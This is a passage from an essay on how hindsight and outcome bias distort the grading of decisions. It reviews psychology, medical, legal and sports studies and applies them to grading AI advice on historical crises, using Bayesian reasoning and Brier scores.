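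In 1991 Jay Christensen-Szalanski and Cynthia Willham pooled earlier studies of hindsight bias in a meta-analysis and found a small average effect, a correlation of 0.17. This is about 0.35 in Cohen's d, the measure most later studies use, which divides the difference between two group averages by the typical spread of individual answers. At 0.35, the two groups' answers overlap heavily. General-knowledge questions of the kind an almanac can answer sometimes produced unusually large effects. The researchers estimated that the bias would change the decisions of between 0% and 27% of people, depending on how familiar the task was and what kind of result people heard about.

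A later meta-analysis by Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues (2004) drew on a larger set of studies. Both meta-analyses were done before psychologists commonly preregistered their experiments, which means publicly fixing the hypothesis and analysis before collecting data. Journals have tended to favour positive results, so the averages may be too high.

Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated two experiments in what they describe as very close replications. The first was Fischhoff's Experiment 2, in which people try to answer as if they did not know the ending. With 890 participants, they found a clear bias, with an average d of 0.60. The second was from Slovic and Fischhoff (1977), *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, in which people judged whether a scientific finding would occur again. With 608 participants, d was 0.40, so hearing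 a result also affected expectations about the future.

Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025), in a preprint also called *Hindsight Bias*, got a different result in a preregistered direct replication of Experiment 2 with 431 people in Brazil. They found no significant difference between people who knew the ending and people who did not. When they pooled all their comparisons in an exploratory analysis, the effect was small (d = 0.12). They also asked about depressive symptoms, which some earlier work had linked to hindsight bias, and found no link.

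Seda and colleagues conclude from this that the 1975 experiment replicates poorly, but their data don't support so strong a conclusion. If they spread 431 people evenly over the five groups of Fischhoff's design, each group had about 86. Comparisons of that size would almost always detect an effect as large as Chen's but would usually miss one of 0.12. The result is therefore good evidence against a large effect in their sample but weak evidence against a small one. Their 95% confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.37 is oddly lopsided around 0.12, so one of the numbers may be a misprint. If the interval is right, it excludes zero.

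FORRT's replication atlas, an online register of repeated studies, lists three replications of Fischhoff's 1975 paper, two that failed and one that succeeded. It has probably counted one failure twice. One of the failed entries is the Brazilian preprint. The other, a 2024 entry under the name Pinto, has a similar title, also adds depressive symptoms, and reports its null result in almost the same words, although neither entry confirms that they are the same project. If they are, the count is one success and one failure, and the success had about twice as many participants as the failure.

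Nobody has established why Chen's team and Seda's team got such different results. They studied different populations in different languages, and Fischhoff's results for Experiment 2 varied considerably between passages. It is reasonable to conclude that the bias is real and usually modest, and that its size depends on the case and the people judging it. A tester who wants to know how strongly it affects her graders will have to measure it in them.

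### Whether expertise protects

Roese and Vohs conclude that expertise may reduce hindsight bias in some circumstances but gives no general protection, so choosing historians or former diplomats to grade advice on a crisis would not reliably prevent it. In theory, experts should show less bias because they make better forecasts to begin with, which leaves less room for a known result to pull their estimates, and because they remember their earlier judgements better. The 1991 meta-analysis did find less bias among experts, but the 2004 one, which included more studies and defined expertise more tightly, found no relation.

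Both meta-analyses cover many kinds of task, while Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, studied professional observers of world politics, the kind of expert a tester would recruit. A covering law is a general rule that explains a class of events, such as the rule that nuclear powers avoid war with one another because each fears retaliation. Experts who were strongly committed to such a rule and preferred settled explanations were more likely to reject claims that history had nearly gone another way. Knowing a theory can therefore make a result look more inevitable, because the theory supplies the causal story that strengthens this form of the bias.

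Tetlock and Lebow also asked specialists how inevitable certain past outcomes had been, including the peaceful end of the Cuban missile crisis. When the specialists considered the alternative endings in detail, they judged those endings more likely. Yet listing the ways a crisis could have turned violent adds no information about the crisis. If a specialist puts the chance of any violent ending at 10%, and then gives 8% to a local clash, 6% to a conventional war elsewhere and 4% to a nuclear exchange, the parts add up to 18%, so at least one of her answers must be wrong, but we can't tell which from the exercise.

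No one asked these specialists for estimates in October 1962, so the study has no baseline from people who did not know the ending and cannot show how much of the specialists' confidence was hindsight. A specialist could have good reasons to believe that the crisis was always likely to end peacefully. The finding about detailed lists is more troubling for a tester, because it means that an expert grader's odds depend partly on how the question is laid out. The same advice could get different marks under a rubric that lists only "war" and one that names six kinds of war.

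### Evidence that pointed the other way

In the spring of 1974, the Oregon State Penitentiary released Carl Bowles, a convicted murderer who had been a model prisoner, on an overnight pass, and he promptly fled. A local newspaper then declared that his record, "as we read it now", showed that he could not be trusted. Fischhoff uses the case to show how knowing the ending changes the way people interpret evidence. If Bowles had come back, his good behaviour in prison would have seemed a sound reason for the pass. Once he had fled, critics could read the same behaviour quite differently, and the warden who had relied on it looked irresponsible or incompetent. Fischhoff points out that the warden may have been justified in thinking an escape very unlikely.

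Graders of AI advice face the same temptation. Suppose the system in the Cuban example argues against a blockade because the analysts of 19 October expected the Soviets to press hard elsewhere to end it. A grader who knows that Khrushchev withdrew the missiles is likely to think the adviser overrated that warning. If the Soviets had responded by cutting off West Berlin, the same warning would look like the most important sentence in the file, and an adviser who ignored it would seem careless. The analysts' paper and the adviser's reading of it are the same in both cases.

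If readers who do not know the ending would put the chance of a peaceful blockade at 50%, and knowing the ending doubles the odds, a grader who knows it would put the chance at 67%. Advice that estimated 50% would then look 17 points too pessimistic to her, and she may take the difference as evidence of poor analysis. Doubling is the average from Fischhoff's first experiment, and with an effect as small as the Brazilian one the gap would be much less noticeable. The error would still count against every adviser who took the evidence against a peaceful outcome seriously, and a comparison of several AI systems would favour whichever one gave that evidence the least weight.

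Graders may also fault an adviser for leaving something out. Someone who knows how the crisis ended can easily pick out the facts that led there, so an adviser who left one out seems to have missed the obvious. Fischhoff's students made this mistake when they assumed that others who didn't know the ending would have seen the same facts as important. Telling graders to disregard the ending probably won't be enough, since that instruction did little in Experiment 2, and Fischhoff's 2025 review found that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect.

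## How the result changes the grade when the odds are known

A tester who worries about hindsight can print the odds in the case file, so graders don't have to estimate them. Baron and Hershey tested whether the outcome still changes the grade when graders have the odds. In each of five experiments, they described a decision made under uncertainty, gave the raters everything the decision-maker had known, and then reported the outcome.

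### Surgery, gambles and card decks

In Experiment 1, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania rated 15 medical decisions. In one case, a 55-year-old man had stopped working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to go ahead. The operation succeeded in one version of the case, and the man died in another. The students rated the thinking behind the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite choice inexcusable). The decision averaged 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Over all seven matched pairs, the average gap was 0.70.

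Some of the cases had a correct rating. In these cases, a physician had to choose between two tests that distinguish two equally likely diseases, one always curable and the other curable a third of the time. Test 1 was better at detecting the curable disease and Test 2 at detecting the other, and on the stated figures the patient had a 59% chance of a cure with either. The correct rating for choosing Test 1 was therefore 0, meaning that the decision and its opposite are equally good. The students' ratings were close to 0 when the patient recovered (−0.07 or −0.22, depending on which disease the test had indicated) but much lower when the treatment failed (−1.30 or −1.35).

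Medical odds are rarely known so precisely, and the students may not have believed them. In Experiment 3, Baron and Hershey therefore used gambles and told 40 raters to assume that a fair roulette wheel settled each one. In one case, a man could choose between $200 for certain and an 80% chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. Raters scored his decision to gamble 7.5 on a scale from −30 to 30 when he won and −6.5 when he lost.

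In Experiment 4, raters judged the physician instead of the decision. They predicted the physician's future competence, as if prospective patients would use the predictions to choose a doctor. They knew that hospital staff would perform the operation and that the physician had no say in who did it, so a death was not evidence about the physician's surgical skill. They still predicted slightly lower competence after bad outcomes.

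| Experiment | Raters | What they rated | Gap between good and bad endings | Gap as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Medical decisions | 0.70 (scale −3 to 3) | 12% |
| 2 | 41 | Surgery chosen by a physician | 4.97 (scale −30 to 30) | 8% |
| 2 | 41 | Surgery chosen by the patient | 4.15 (scale −30 to 30) | 7% |
| 2 | 41 | Decisions about a cancer test | 3.50 (scale −30 to 30) | 6% |
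| 3 | 40 | Gambles | 9.91 (scale −30 to 30) | 17% |
| 4 | 29 | Medical decisions | 2.90 (scale −30 to 30) | 5% |
| 4 | 25 of the 29 | The physician's future competence | 3.41 (scale 0 to 100) | 3% |

Experiment 5 does not fit in the table because it mainly measured whether students would delegate a decision, rather than how they graded one. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students in a class on decision-making whether they would let a classmate choose gambles for them, and at what price. Each student saw only one outcome. The classmate chose one of two decks to draw from, and a red card won $20 for both of them. Half the cards in one deck were red, as in any ordinary deck, and nobody knew the mix in the other.

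In two of the four versions, the classmate chose the mystery deck first and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching was slightly foolish if the first card was red, since a red card is some evidence that the mystery deck is rich in red, but sensible if it was black. The losing classmate had therefore decided better than the winning one. Yet of the 29 students who saw the classmate win, 13 became more willing to delegate and one became less willing. Of the 29 who saw a loss, three became more willing and 12 less. An official faces a similar choice when deciding whether to keep using an AI system after following its advice once or twice.

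Most raters thought the outcome should not affect their ratings. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students in Experiment 1, and seven said they should ignore the outcome, while one was unsure. The seven still showed a significant bias. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcome, but all four had rated the successes higher on average. In Experiment 4, the researchers used ratings only from people who said afterwards that outcomes were irrelevant to them, and successes still got higher ratings.

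### A replication with 692 people

Twenty students are too few to measure the size of the effect well. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated only the bypass operation case from Experiment 1, with 692 people recruited online, and preregistered their hypotheses and analysis. They also changed the design from within participants, where each person rates both endings, to between participants, where each person reads one, so nobody could repeat a remembered answer. This is also closer to real grading, since a grader normally knows one ending.

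The decision to operate received an average rating of 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a death. On the original scale, 2 means "correct, all things considered" and 1 means correct although the opposite would be reasonable too, so a death lowered the rating by about one verbal grade. The effect size was d = 1.10 when the physician had decided and 0.77 when the patient had. For the same two pairs of cases, the effect sizes in the 1988 data were 0.53 and 0.21, but these are hard to compare with the new ones because the 1988 participants rated both versions.

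The replication probably shows the effect at its strongest. Before rating anything, participants had to correctly answer four questions about the case, including whether the operation had succeeded. Aiyer and colleagues acknowledge that this may have drawn attention to the outcome or suggested that it should matter. They also tested only one scenario, and some participants objected to a physician deciding for the patient, which is unrelated to the odds.

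The participants differed sharply from the Pennsylvania students on whether outcomes should count. When asked if they should take the outcome into account, they averaged more than 4 on a scale where 5 means "definitely yes", and only 44 people answered 1 or 2. Some may have thought the question was about weighing possible outcomes in advance, which any good decision-maker does. They also answered after rating the decision, so a few may have been defending their rating. Still, a tester who recruits graders from the general public should not assume that they share the decision analyst's view of outcomes. The 44 who said outcomes should not count showed the bias too, rating the decision 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a death, though with so few people the size of that gap is very uncertain.

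The researchers also asked participants how responsible the decision-maker was. Participants assigned more responsibility after a success (6.01 out of 7) than after a failure (5.51), the opposite of what the researchers had predicted and earlier work on road accidents had suggested. They held patients more responsible than physicians. The data did not support the idea that people rated the decision lower after a death because they held somebody responsible for it.

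### Doctors who review other doctors

Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, tested whether the severity of harm to a patient affected how 112 practising anaesthetists judged the care. They took 21 cases in which a patient had come to harm under anaesthesia, some temporarily and some permanently. For each case they wrote a second version, identical except that temporary harm became permanent or permanent harm became temporary. They randomly divided the cases into two sets so that each reviewer saw only one version of a case. The reviewers, who did not know the purpose of the study, rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge.

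When the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, the share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points. When they changed a permanent injury to a temporary one, it rose by 28. In 15 of the 21 pairs, worse injuries were significantly associated with harsher ratings. The reviewers were anaesthetists judging the kind of care they provided in their own work, and they relied on their own sense of prudent practice rather than a fixed checklist. But they were not given the odds, so the 31-point drop may include hindsight as well as outcome bias.

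In *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*, Cooper reports a talk by Frederick Cheney, one of the three researchers, about a related study in which pairs of reviewers independently read the same insurance files. The reviewers agreed fairly well on cases with permanent injuries but only slightly on those with temporary ones. They may have agreed more on the permanent injuries because those injuries inclined both reviewers to find fault. A panel that agrees on its marks may therefore share a bias, which a tester who checks only for agreement would miss.

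Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, added a group that neither Baron and Hershey nor Caplan's team had, one that heard no ending. They sent four cases to 191 Dutch doctors, mostly emergency physicians, and assigned each doctor at random to a good ending, a bad ending or none. The quality of the care varied by design from excellent to poor. This is the share of doctors who called the care adequate in the three cases where the ending made a difference:

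| Case and intended quality of care | Good ending | No ending | Bad ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain (good) | 88% | 84% | 44% |
| Trauma (below average) | 43% | 31% | 9% |
| Chest pain (poor) | 24% | 8% | 5% |

The bad ending halved approval of the good care, while the good ending hardly raised it. For the poor care, the good ending raised approval and the bad ending hardly lowered it, perhaps because approval was already so low. Among doctors who heard no ending, approval was 84% for the abdominal case and 31% for the trauma case. But when the abdominal case ended badly and the trauma case ended well, approval was 44% and 43%. Years of experience made no difference to the ratings.

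The ending had no effect on the grades for the fourth case, in which the doctor had handled a headache excellently. Plaum and colleagues suggest that the doctors grading it recognised the bad outcome as rare whichever ending they read. An earlier American study with the same case also found no significant difference. Advice that nearly everybody can see is excellent may be fairly safe from outcome bias, but the recommendations most worth testing, such as what to do about missiles in Cuba, are seldom that clear.

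### Jurors and a flood

Courts ask jurors to do what a grader of past advice has to do. Under American negligence law, a jury should judge a precaution by what the defendant knew before the accident. Judge Learned Hand expressed the standard as a formula in 1947. A defendant is liable for leaving out a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the injury and L the loss it would cause.

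Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, based an experiment on this formula. Seventy-six Stanford undergraduates listened to a half-hour recording with slides about the city of Duluth, which had to decide whether to pay someone to run a drawbridge through the winter. An operator would cost $100,000 a year and prevent a flood that would cause $1,000,000 in damage, so hiring one was worthwhile if the yearly chance of a flood exceeded 10%. A meteorologist testified that the river had risen dangerously in five of the past 60 years, or about 8%, and had never reached the level of the new bridge.

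Some students heard this evidence at a planning meeting before any flood, and 6 of 25 (24%) voted to hire the operator. The others heard it at a trial, after the city had hired nobody, debris had jammed under the bridge in the first winter, and a flooded bakery had sued. Of these 51 mock jurors, 29 (57%) found the city negligent for making the same choice as three-quarters of the planners. About half of the jurors had also heard the judge warn against hindsight, but the warning made no measurable difference.

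The students were not a typical jury, and they did not deliberate together. A trial may also put people in a mood to blame someone, which a planning meeting does not. Kamin and Rachlinski add that the planners may have been the ones who were wrong, since people may underestimate a danger that has not yet happened. The experiment therefore shows that the two groups judged differently, but it does not establish that the jurors' odds were less accurate.

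The same problem arises with police searches, even though what officers find cannot make a search legal. Kamin and Rachlinski describe a 1989 experiment by Jonathan Casper and his colleagues, who asked students and adults called for jury service to assess a suit against officers accused of an illegal search. Both groups sympathised more with the person suing when the search had found nothing than when it had found damning evidence against him.

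### Coaches after a one-point game

Everyone in these studies judged somebody else's decision on paper, with nothing at stake. Professional basketball coaches repeatedly judge their own decisions and can lose their jobs over the results. *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* (Lefgren, Platt and Price, 2015) examines how these coaches revise their strategy after a game. A team that loses by one point has played about as well as a team that wins by one, so coaches can learn almost the same thing about their choices from either result. If they respond very differently to narrow wins and narrow losses, they are responding to the result itself.

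In Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game*, Price reports that across more than 20,000 NBA games, coaches were 17% more likely to change their starting line-up after a close loss than after a close win, even when they had expected to lose. They also reacted to pure luck. No coach controls how well the other side shoots free throws, but according to Dawn's *Sometimes you win, sometimes you lose* (2014), a coach was half a percentage point more likely to change the line-up if the opponents had made 80% of theirs rather than 70%. The effect is small, but it is hard to explain as anything other than a mistake.

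The changes seem to have done harm. BYU News' *Moral victories might spare you losing again*, from the researchers' own university, attributes about one extra loss per team each season to them. In an earlier version of the paper, Lefgren and colleagues found the same habit among professional football coaches. Meier, Flepp and Franck, in *Replication*, independently confirmed the basketball result.

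A coach may know that his line-up was sound and change it anyway because the owner and the fans want to see him do something, so the change is not quite a grade of his decision. There would still be outcome bias, but on the part of the owner and the fans.

### Why the result changes the mark

A bad result may lead people to look for faults in the decision. When a patient dies on the operating table, the risk of death seems a stronger argument against operating, although it was just as strong before. Baron and Hershey tested this explanation in Experiment 2 by having people rate how much each argument for and against a decision mattered. The explanation predicts that arguments in favour will carry more weight after a good result. This happened when a physician had chosen surgery, but not when a patient had chosen the same surgery, nor in the cases about a cancer test. In Experiment 3, which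 used gambles, it happened for bets that people had taken but not for those they had turned down. The explanation therefore accounts for at most part of the gap in grades. Even that part is uncertain, because the raters had already graded the decision when they weighed the arguments, and may have chosen weights to match their grades.

Knowing the result may also change how likely people think it was, which is the hindsight bias that Fischhoff measured. Baron and Hershey's design was meant to exclude this. The roulette wheel does so most convincingly, since raters have no reason to think that a fair wheel was bound to stop where it did, yet the gap in grades was widest for the gambles. In some cases in Experiment 4, raters read that one hospital study put the risk of death at 12% and another at 4%, so they could believe the higher figure after a death. The gap in these cases was not significantly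 different from the gap in cases with a single stated risk of 8%, but with 29 raters, the test could have missed a moderate difference. Baron and Hershey also acknowledge that people may not believe what they read about how much the decision-maker knew.

When the odds are unstated, hindsight probably explains much of the outcome's effect on the grade. Plaum and colleagues asked their doctors how likely a bad outcome had been. For the abdominal case, the average answer was 15% when the case had no ending and 32% when it ended badly. In Kamin and Rachlinski's experiment, students acting as jurors also gave higher odds of a flood than those acting as planners. But jurors and planners who reached the same verdict gave nearly the same odds. The jurors may have decided first that the city was at fault and then picked a number above 10% to justify it. The experiment can't distinguish this from hindsight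 raising their estimates.

Finally, some people reward luck knowingly. One of Baron and Hershey's raters wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions", as if luck were a lasting trait like skill. Leaving out raters who say outcomes should count removes the people who do this openly, and the gap remained after that in Experiment 4 and among the 44 sceptics in the replication. Knowing use of the result may still explain a good deal of the replication's overall gap, because many participants thought outcomes should matter. People who read of a success were also more inclined to think that most others would have made the same choice, and in an exploratory analysis Aiyer and colleagues traced about 15% of the effect to this belief.

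To separate these causes properly, researchers would need a single experiment that gives raters the odds, records what odds they believe and whether they think the outcome should count, and includes a group that isn't told the outcome. Each of these studies has some of these features, but none has all four.

### From a rating scale to a rubric

The following conversion is an illustration, since none of these experiments graded advice from an AI system. The replication's gap of 1.10 points lies on a scale six points wide, from −3 to 3. Stretched to a rubric that runs from 0 to 10, it becomes

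1.10 × 10 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.8 marks

Suppose that two AI systems each advise on a different past crisis, and that in each case the government did what the system recommends. Graders who don't know the endings would give System A 7.5 for careful advice and System B 6.5 for weaker advice. A's crisis ended badly and B's ended well. If the good ending adds half the gap (0.9 points) and the bad ending subtracts the other half, A gets 6.6 and B gets 7.4, so the weaker advice gets the higher grade. If the whole gap comes from the bad ending, as nearly all of it did in the Dutch abdominal case, A drops to 5.7 and B stays at 6.5, so B still scores higher.

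Experiment 4's gap in decision ratings converts to only about half a mark, so A would still lead comfortably. An effect that small can reverse the order of two advisers only if their grades were already close.

If two systems advise on the same crisis and recommend the same option, knowing the outcome should raise or lower both grades together without changing their ranking. If one recommends Kennedy's blockade and the other an air strike, graders know of a good result only for the blockade.

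Testing on many cases reduces the effect of luck if good and bad endings occur at random. If a good ending earns 1.8 marks more than a bad one and the two are equally likely, two equally good advisers who each face one case would typically score about 1.3 marks apart. After 25 cases each, the typical difference would be about 0.3. But endings aren't random when testers choose famous decisions for their results. If most cases are celebrated successes, a system that tends to recommend what the leaders did will gain marks on nearly every one, however many cases the tester adds.

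## Grading by results: what an outcome can and cannot show

Baron and Hershey could call the use of outcomes a bias because their raters had all the information the decision-maker had. People who judge everyday decisions seldom have that much, so for them a result can be fair evidence. A tester who wants to grade AI advice by results needs to know how much evidence one result provides and when it provides none. Often the advice has no result, because nobody took it.

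### When a result is evidence

Baron and Hershey sort the facts about a decision by who has them. Only the decision-maker has "actor information", only the person judging has "judge information", which includes the outcome, and both have "joint information". The outcome can be a clue to the actor information, and it is most useful when decision-makers have a motive to conceal what they knew. If an official hides three warnings he ignored, the disaster that followed can still be a clue that he had them.

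Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, later asked when judging by results is justified. In a reply, *Judgment by Outcomes*, Lipshitz (1995) summarised their complaint that research had not shown judging by results to be a bias. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows why researchers have to establish this.

Suppose that sound choices succeed 70% of the time and unsound ones 50%. The grader knows nothing else about a choice and thinks it equally likely to be sound or unsound. If it succeeds, the chance that it was sound becomes

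(0.5 × 0.7) ÷ (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.35 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 58%

If it fails, the chance becomes

(0.5 × 0.3) ÷ (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.15 ÷ 0.40 = 37.5%

A success multiplies the odds that the choice was sound by 0.7 ÷ 0.5 = 1.4, and a failure multiplies them by 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6. Statisticians call this multiplier the likelihood ratio. A result with a ratio of 1 is no evidence either way. Here, a failure shifts the odds more than a success does because success is more common and so less surprising.

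Wittlin (2016), in *Hindsight Evidence*, makes the same argument for courts with a starker example. In it, half of 200 decisions are good and half are bad. Three-quarters of the good ones turn out well and three-quarters of the bad ones turn out badly. A bad outcome then raises the chance that the decision was bad from 50% to 75%, and a good outcome lowers it to 25%. The likelihood ratio is 3, compared with 1.4 in the earlier example. Both sets of figures are invented, and the true ratio depends on the field. In foreign policy, where rival governments and accidents also affect the result, it is probably nearer to 1 than to 3.

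A few results are weak evidence when each success multiplies the odds that an adviser is sound by only 1.4 and each failure multiplies them by 0.6. Suppose an adviser is either consistently sound or consistently unsound, and a government follows ten of its recommendations. Seven succeed, as many as one would expect from a sound adviser. These results multiply the odds by 1.4⁷ × 0.6³ ≈ 2.3, so a grader who began undecided would be about 69% sure that the adviser is sound. She would need roughly 36 results in the same proportion to be 95% sure.

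A result can be evidence of what a decision-maker saw, as a police shooting case shows. In *Sherrod v. Berry*, which an American appeals court decided in 1988, an officer had approached a car whose passenger fitted the description of a robber. The driver, who was unarmed, reached into his coat, and the officer shot him dead. The officer said the movement had looked like a man going for a gun, which other witnesses disputed. Most of the judges held that the jury should not learn that the driver was unarmed, because the officer had not known it when he fired. The dissenters thought it would help the jury decide how the driver had moved and whether to believe the officer. Their reasoning fits the Bayesian argument. A man without a gun is less likely to move as if he were drawing one, so the missing gun is some evidence about what the officer saw.

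Lipshitz objects that Hershey and Baron's criticism rests on a probabilistic version of a fallacy, affirming the consequent. In the ordinary version, someone reasons that bad decisions lead to bad results, this result was bad, and so the decision was bad. The objection is right about a grader who draws so firm a conclusion. By Bayes' rule, a bad result only makes it more likely that the decision was bad, and only where sound decisions fail less often than unsound ones. Lawyers still disagree about whether people keep the inference that modest. *The skewing effect of outcome evidence* (Pelled, 2023) describes supporters who say that judges and juries properly update their estimates of fault, and opponents who say that hindsight bias distorts those estimates.

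### When the result adds nothing

The Bayesian argument applies only when the grader is unsure whether the choice was sound. A grader who knows what the decision-maker knew and valued, and what odds that information supported, can work out whether the choice was sound before learning the outcome. Her probability that it was sound is then 0 or 100%, and no likelihood ratio can change it.

In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, a heart patient faces an 8% risk of dying in a bypass operation. If he dies, the grader learns which of two known possibilities occurred, but nothing about the size of the risk. She also doesn't learn whether the benefit was worth it to him because, as Baron and Hershey point out, an outcome carries no information about what a decision-maker wanted.

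Wittlin draws a similar boundary for courts. She separates the factual question of what circumstances a person acted in from the evaluative question of whether the act was reasonable in those circumstances. Outcomes bear only on the factual question. Her example is a weather forecaster who gives an 80% chance of rain for a Saturday that stays dry. If the person judging him knows that meteorology at the time could not have predicted the dry weather, the outcome has no bearing on his skill, because a better forecaster would have been wrong too. If the person judging him doesn't know why it stayed dry, the outcome may be some evidence that his estimate was poor.

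A shared case file is meant to establish which facts the adviser had, but it does so only if the adviser used nothing else. A language model also draws on its training, which the grader can't fully inspect. Results in a current crisis therefore have some value as evidence, since the model may have picked up something the officials missed. In a past crisis, the model may already know how the crisis ended, so a good result is as likely to reflect memory as insight.

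### When the result shows that the odds were wrong

The grader also needs a correct model of the odds, and in a diplomatic crisis nobody can be sure of having one. The two decks of cards in Baron and Hershey's fifth experiment illustrate the difference between known and uncertain odds. A red card from the ordinary deck is no guide to the next draw, but one from the mystery deck makes another red card more likely. If every mix was equally likely beforehand, the chance rises from one half to two thirds. This helps with later draws from the same deck but doesn't make the first choice of deck any wiser.

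Now suppose a case file says, on an air force's authority, that a raid has a 90% chance of destroying its target. The grader thinks it 80% likely that this figure is right and 20% likely that the true chance was only 40%. The raid fails. A failure had a probability of 10% if the air force was right and 60% if it was wrong, so the chance that it was wrong becomes

(0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.12 ÷ 0.20 = 60%

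One failure has rightly tripled the grader's doubt about the file, but it is not yet evidence against an adviser who recommended the raid because of the 90%. For Wittlin, a result counts against the person who made an estimate only if it tends to show that the estimate was wrong, and the estimate's being wrong tends to show that it was unreasonable. If the file contained signs that the air force exaggerated, the adviser should have noticed them, and a grader who never heard about the failure could have taken off the same marks. If it contained none, the adviser was unlucky, and the tester should leave the mark alone but present the 90% as the air force's claim when she next uses the case.

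After the Cuban missile crisis, American intelligence officers argued over whether a wrong estimate had also been badly reasoned. On 19 September 1962, when Soviet missiles were already arriving in Cuba, they had issued an estimate that such a deployment was unlikely because it would break with Soviet practice. Sherman Kent, who headed the board responsible, later defended the reasoning and said the mistake had been Khrushchev's. But John McCone, the director of the CIA, had suspected missiles since August because he saw little other reason for the new anti-aircraft batteries on the island. The missiles proved only that the estimate was wrong. McCone's dissent is better evidence that the estimators could have avoided the error, since he worked from much the same reports. Even so, in any large organisation somebody will have disagreed with the official view, and in hindsight people notice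 the one who turned out to be right.

### An outcome-based rubric, step by step

A tester who decides to grade by results has to carry out something like these steps:

1. Decide whose interests count and what they were.
2. Choose a date at which to look at the result.
3. Record how those interests stood at that date after the recommended option.
4. Record how they would have stood after the best alternative.
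5. Give marks for the difference.

The coup of August 1953 in Iran shows a problem with grading advice by its results. The American and British intelligence services helped overthrow the prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddegh, whose government had nationalised the British-owned oil industry. Power passed to the Shah, who remained an American ally until the revolution of 1979. Suppose an AI system reads the file as it stood in June 1953 and advises Washington not to back a coup.

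| Whose interests | At the end of 1954 | At the end of 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| American government | A friendly ruler is in power, and American companies hold 40% of a new oil consortium | Revolutionaries have driven out the Shah and are holding American diplomats hostage |
| British government | Oil is flowing again, but the British company has lost its monopoly and has a 40% share | The Shah has gone, and so has the foreign companies' oil agreement |
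| Mosaddegh's supporters | Mosaddegh is in prison | The Shah has gone, but clerics hold power |

A grader judging by American interests in 1954 would mark the system down for advising Washington to pass up a success. Judging by those interests in 1979, she might praise its foresight. If she counts the interests of Iranians who wanted a constitutional government, the advice looks good at either date. She can't tell from the table which cell to use. An adviser to Washington should presumably serve Washington's interests, but an official in 1953 could reasonably have cared more about the next five years than about the next 26, or the reverse.

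The late date has a further weakness. Between 1953 and 1979 the Shah made thousands of decisions, and five American presidents after Eisenhower decided how closely to support him. The longer the tester waits, the more consequences she sees, but the less of them she can attribute to the coup, which is partly why historians still disagree about it. Judging too early is also a problem. Pozniak and Sania complain that simulations of diplomacy rarely count whether an agreement lasts. A tester can fix the date before reading any advice, or ask the adviser to say when its results should be judged. Both rules stop her from choosing a date that suits her verdict, but they don't establish which date is right.

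Steps 3 and 4 require two results, but only one of them happened. The value of advice is the result of following it minus the result of doing something else. The system in the example advised against the coup, which went ahead, so nobody can observe the result of following its advice. Mosaddegh might have fallen without foreign help or survived in office, and the communist Tudeh party might have gained ground, as Washington feared. If the system had recommended the coup, the tester would know the result of following its advice but not the result of doing something else. A friendly government in 1954 counts in favour of the coup only to the extent that Iran would have had a less friendly one without it.

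Grading only the cases where the adviser recommended what the leader did distorts the test, even though those cases have an observed result for the recommended action. If one system agrees with the leaders in 30 of 40 cases and another in 10, the tester grades them on different cases, and the second on very few. She also never sees a result for recommendations that differ from what people would have done anyway. Those recommendations matter most to an official considering whether to use an AI adviser.

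Even the observed result may be unreliable. In *Failing to Win* (2006), Dominic Johnson and Dominic Tierney examined how people decide who has won a war or crisis. They contrasted "score-keeping", which compares material gains and losses with each side's aims, with "match-fixing", in which prior beliefs, dramatic events and pressure from politicians and the media determine the verdict. In the Tet offensive of 1968, communist forces in Vietnam suffered enormous losses and held almost none of the ground they took, but many Americans saw the battle as their own defeat. Johnson and Tierney found the opposite pattern in the Cuban missile crisis, which Americans celebrated as a clear victory although Khrushchev obtained a promise not to invade Cuba and the removal of missiles from Turkey. Most people who judged the crisis in 1963 didn't know about the missiles in Turkey. A tester who fills in step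 3 from a crisis's reputation may therefore be recording a verdict shaped by match-fixing.

### Scoring the forecasts inside the advice

Advice contains forecasts, whether or not the adviser states them. Somebody who recommends a blockade expects it to achieve something. If the tester asks for these expectations as probabilities, she can check them against events, as long as they concern the option that the leader took. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950:

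Brier score = (forecast − result)²

The score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so a lower score is better. Suppose the system reads the file of 20 October 1962 and gives a 70% chance that, if Kennedy blockades Cuba, Khrushchev will agree within a month to remove the missiles. Khrushchev agreed on 28 October, so the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. A forecast of 40% would score 0.36, and a system that answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25. The system can recommend an air strike and still answer the question about the blockade, so the tester can score it even when it disagrees with Kennedy.

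The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting the probability she really believes. If she believes p and reports q, the score she can expect is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Her report affects only (q − p)², which is zero when she is honest. Cruder rules don't have this property. If the tester penalised the distance between the forecast and the result, a forecaster who believed 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%, so she would do better by exaggerating.

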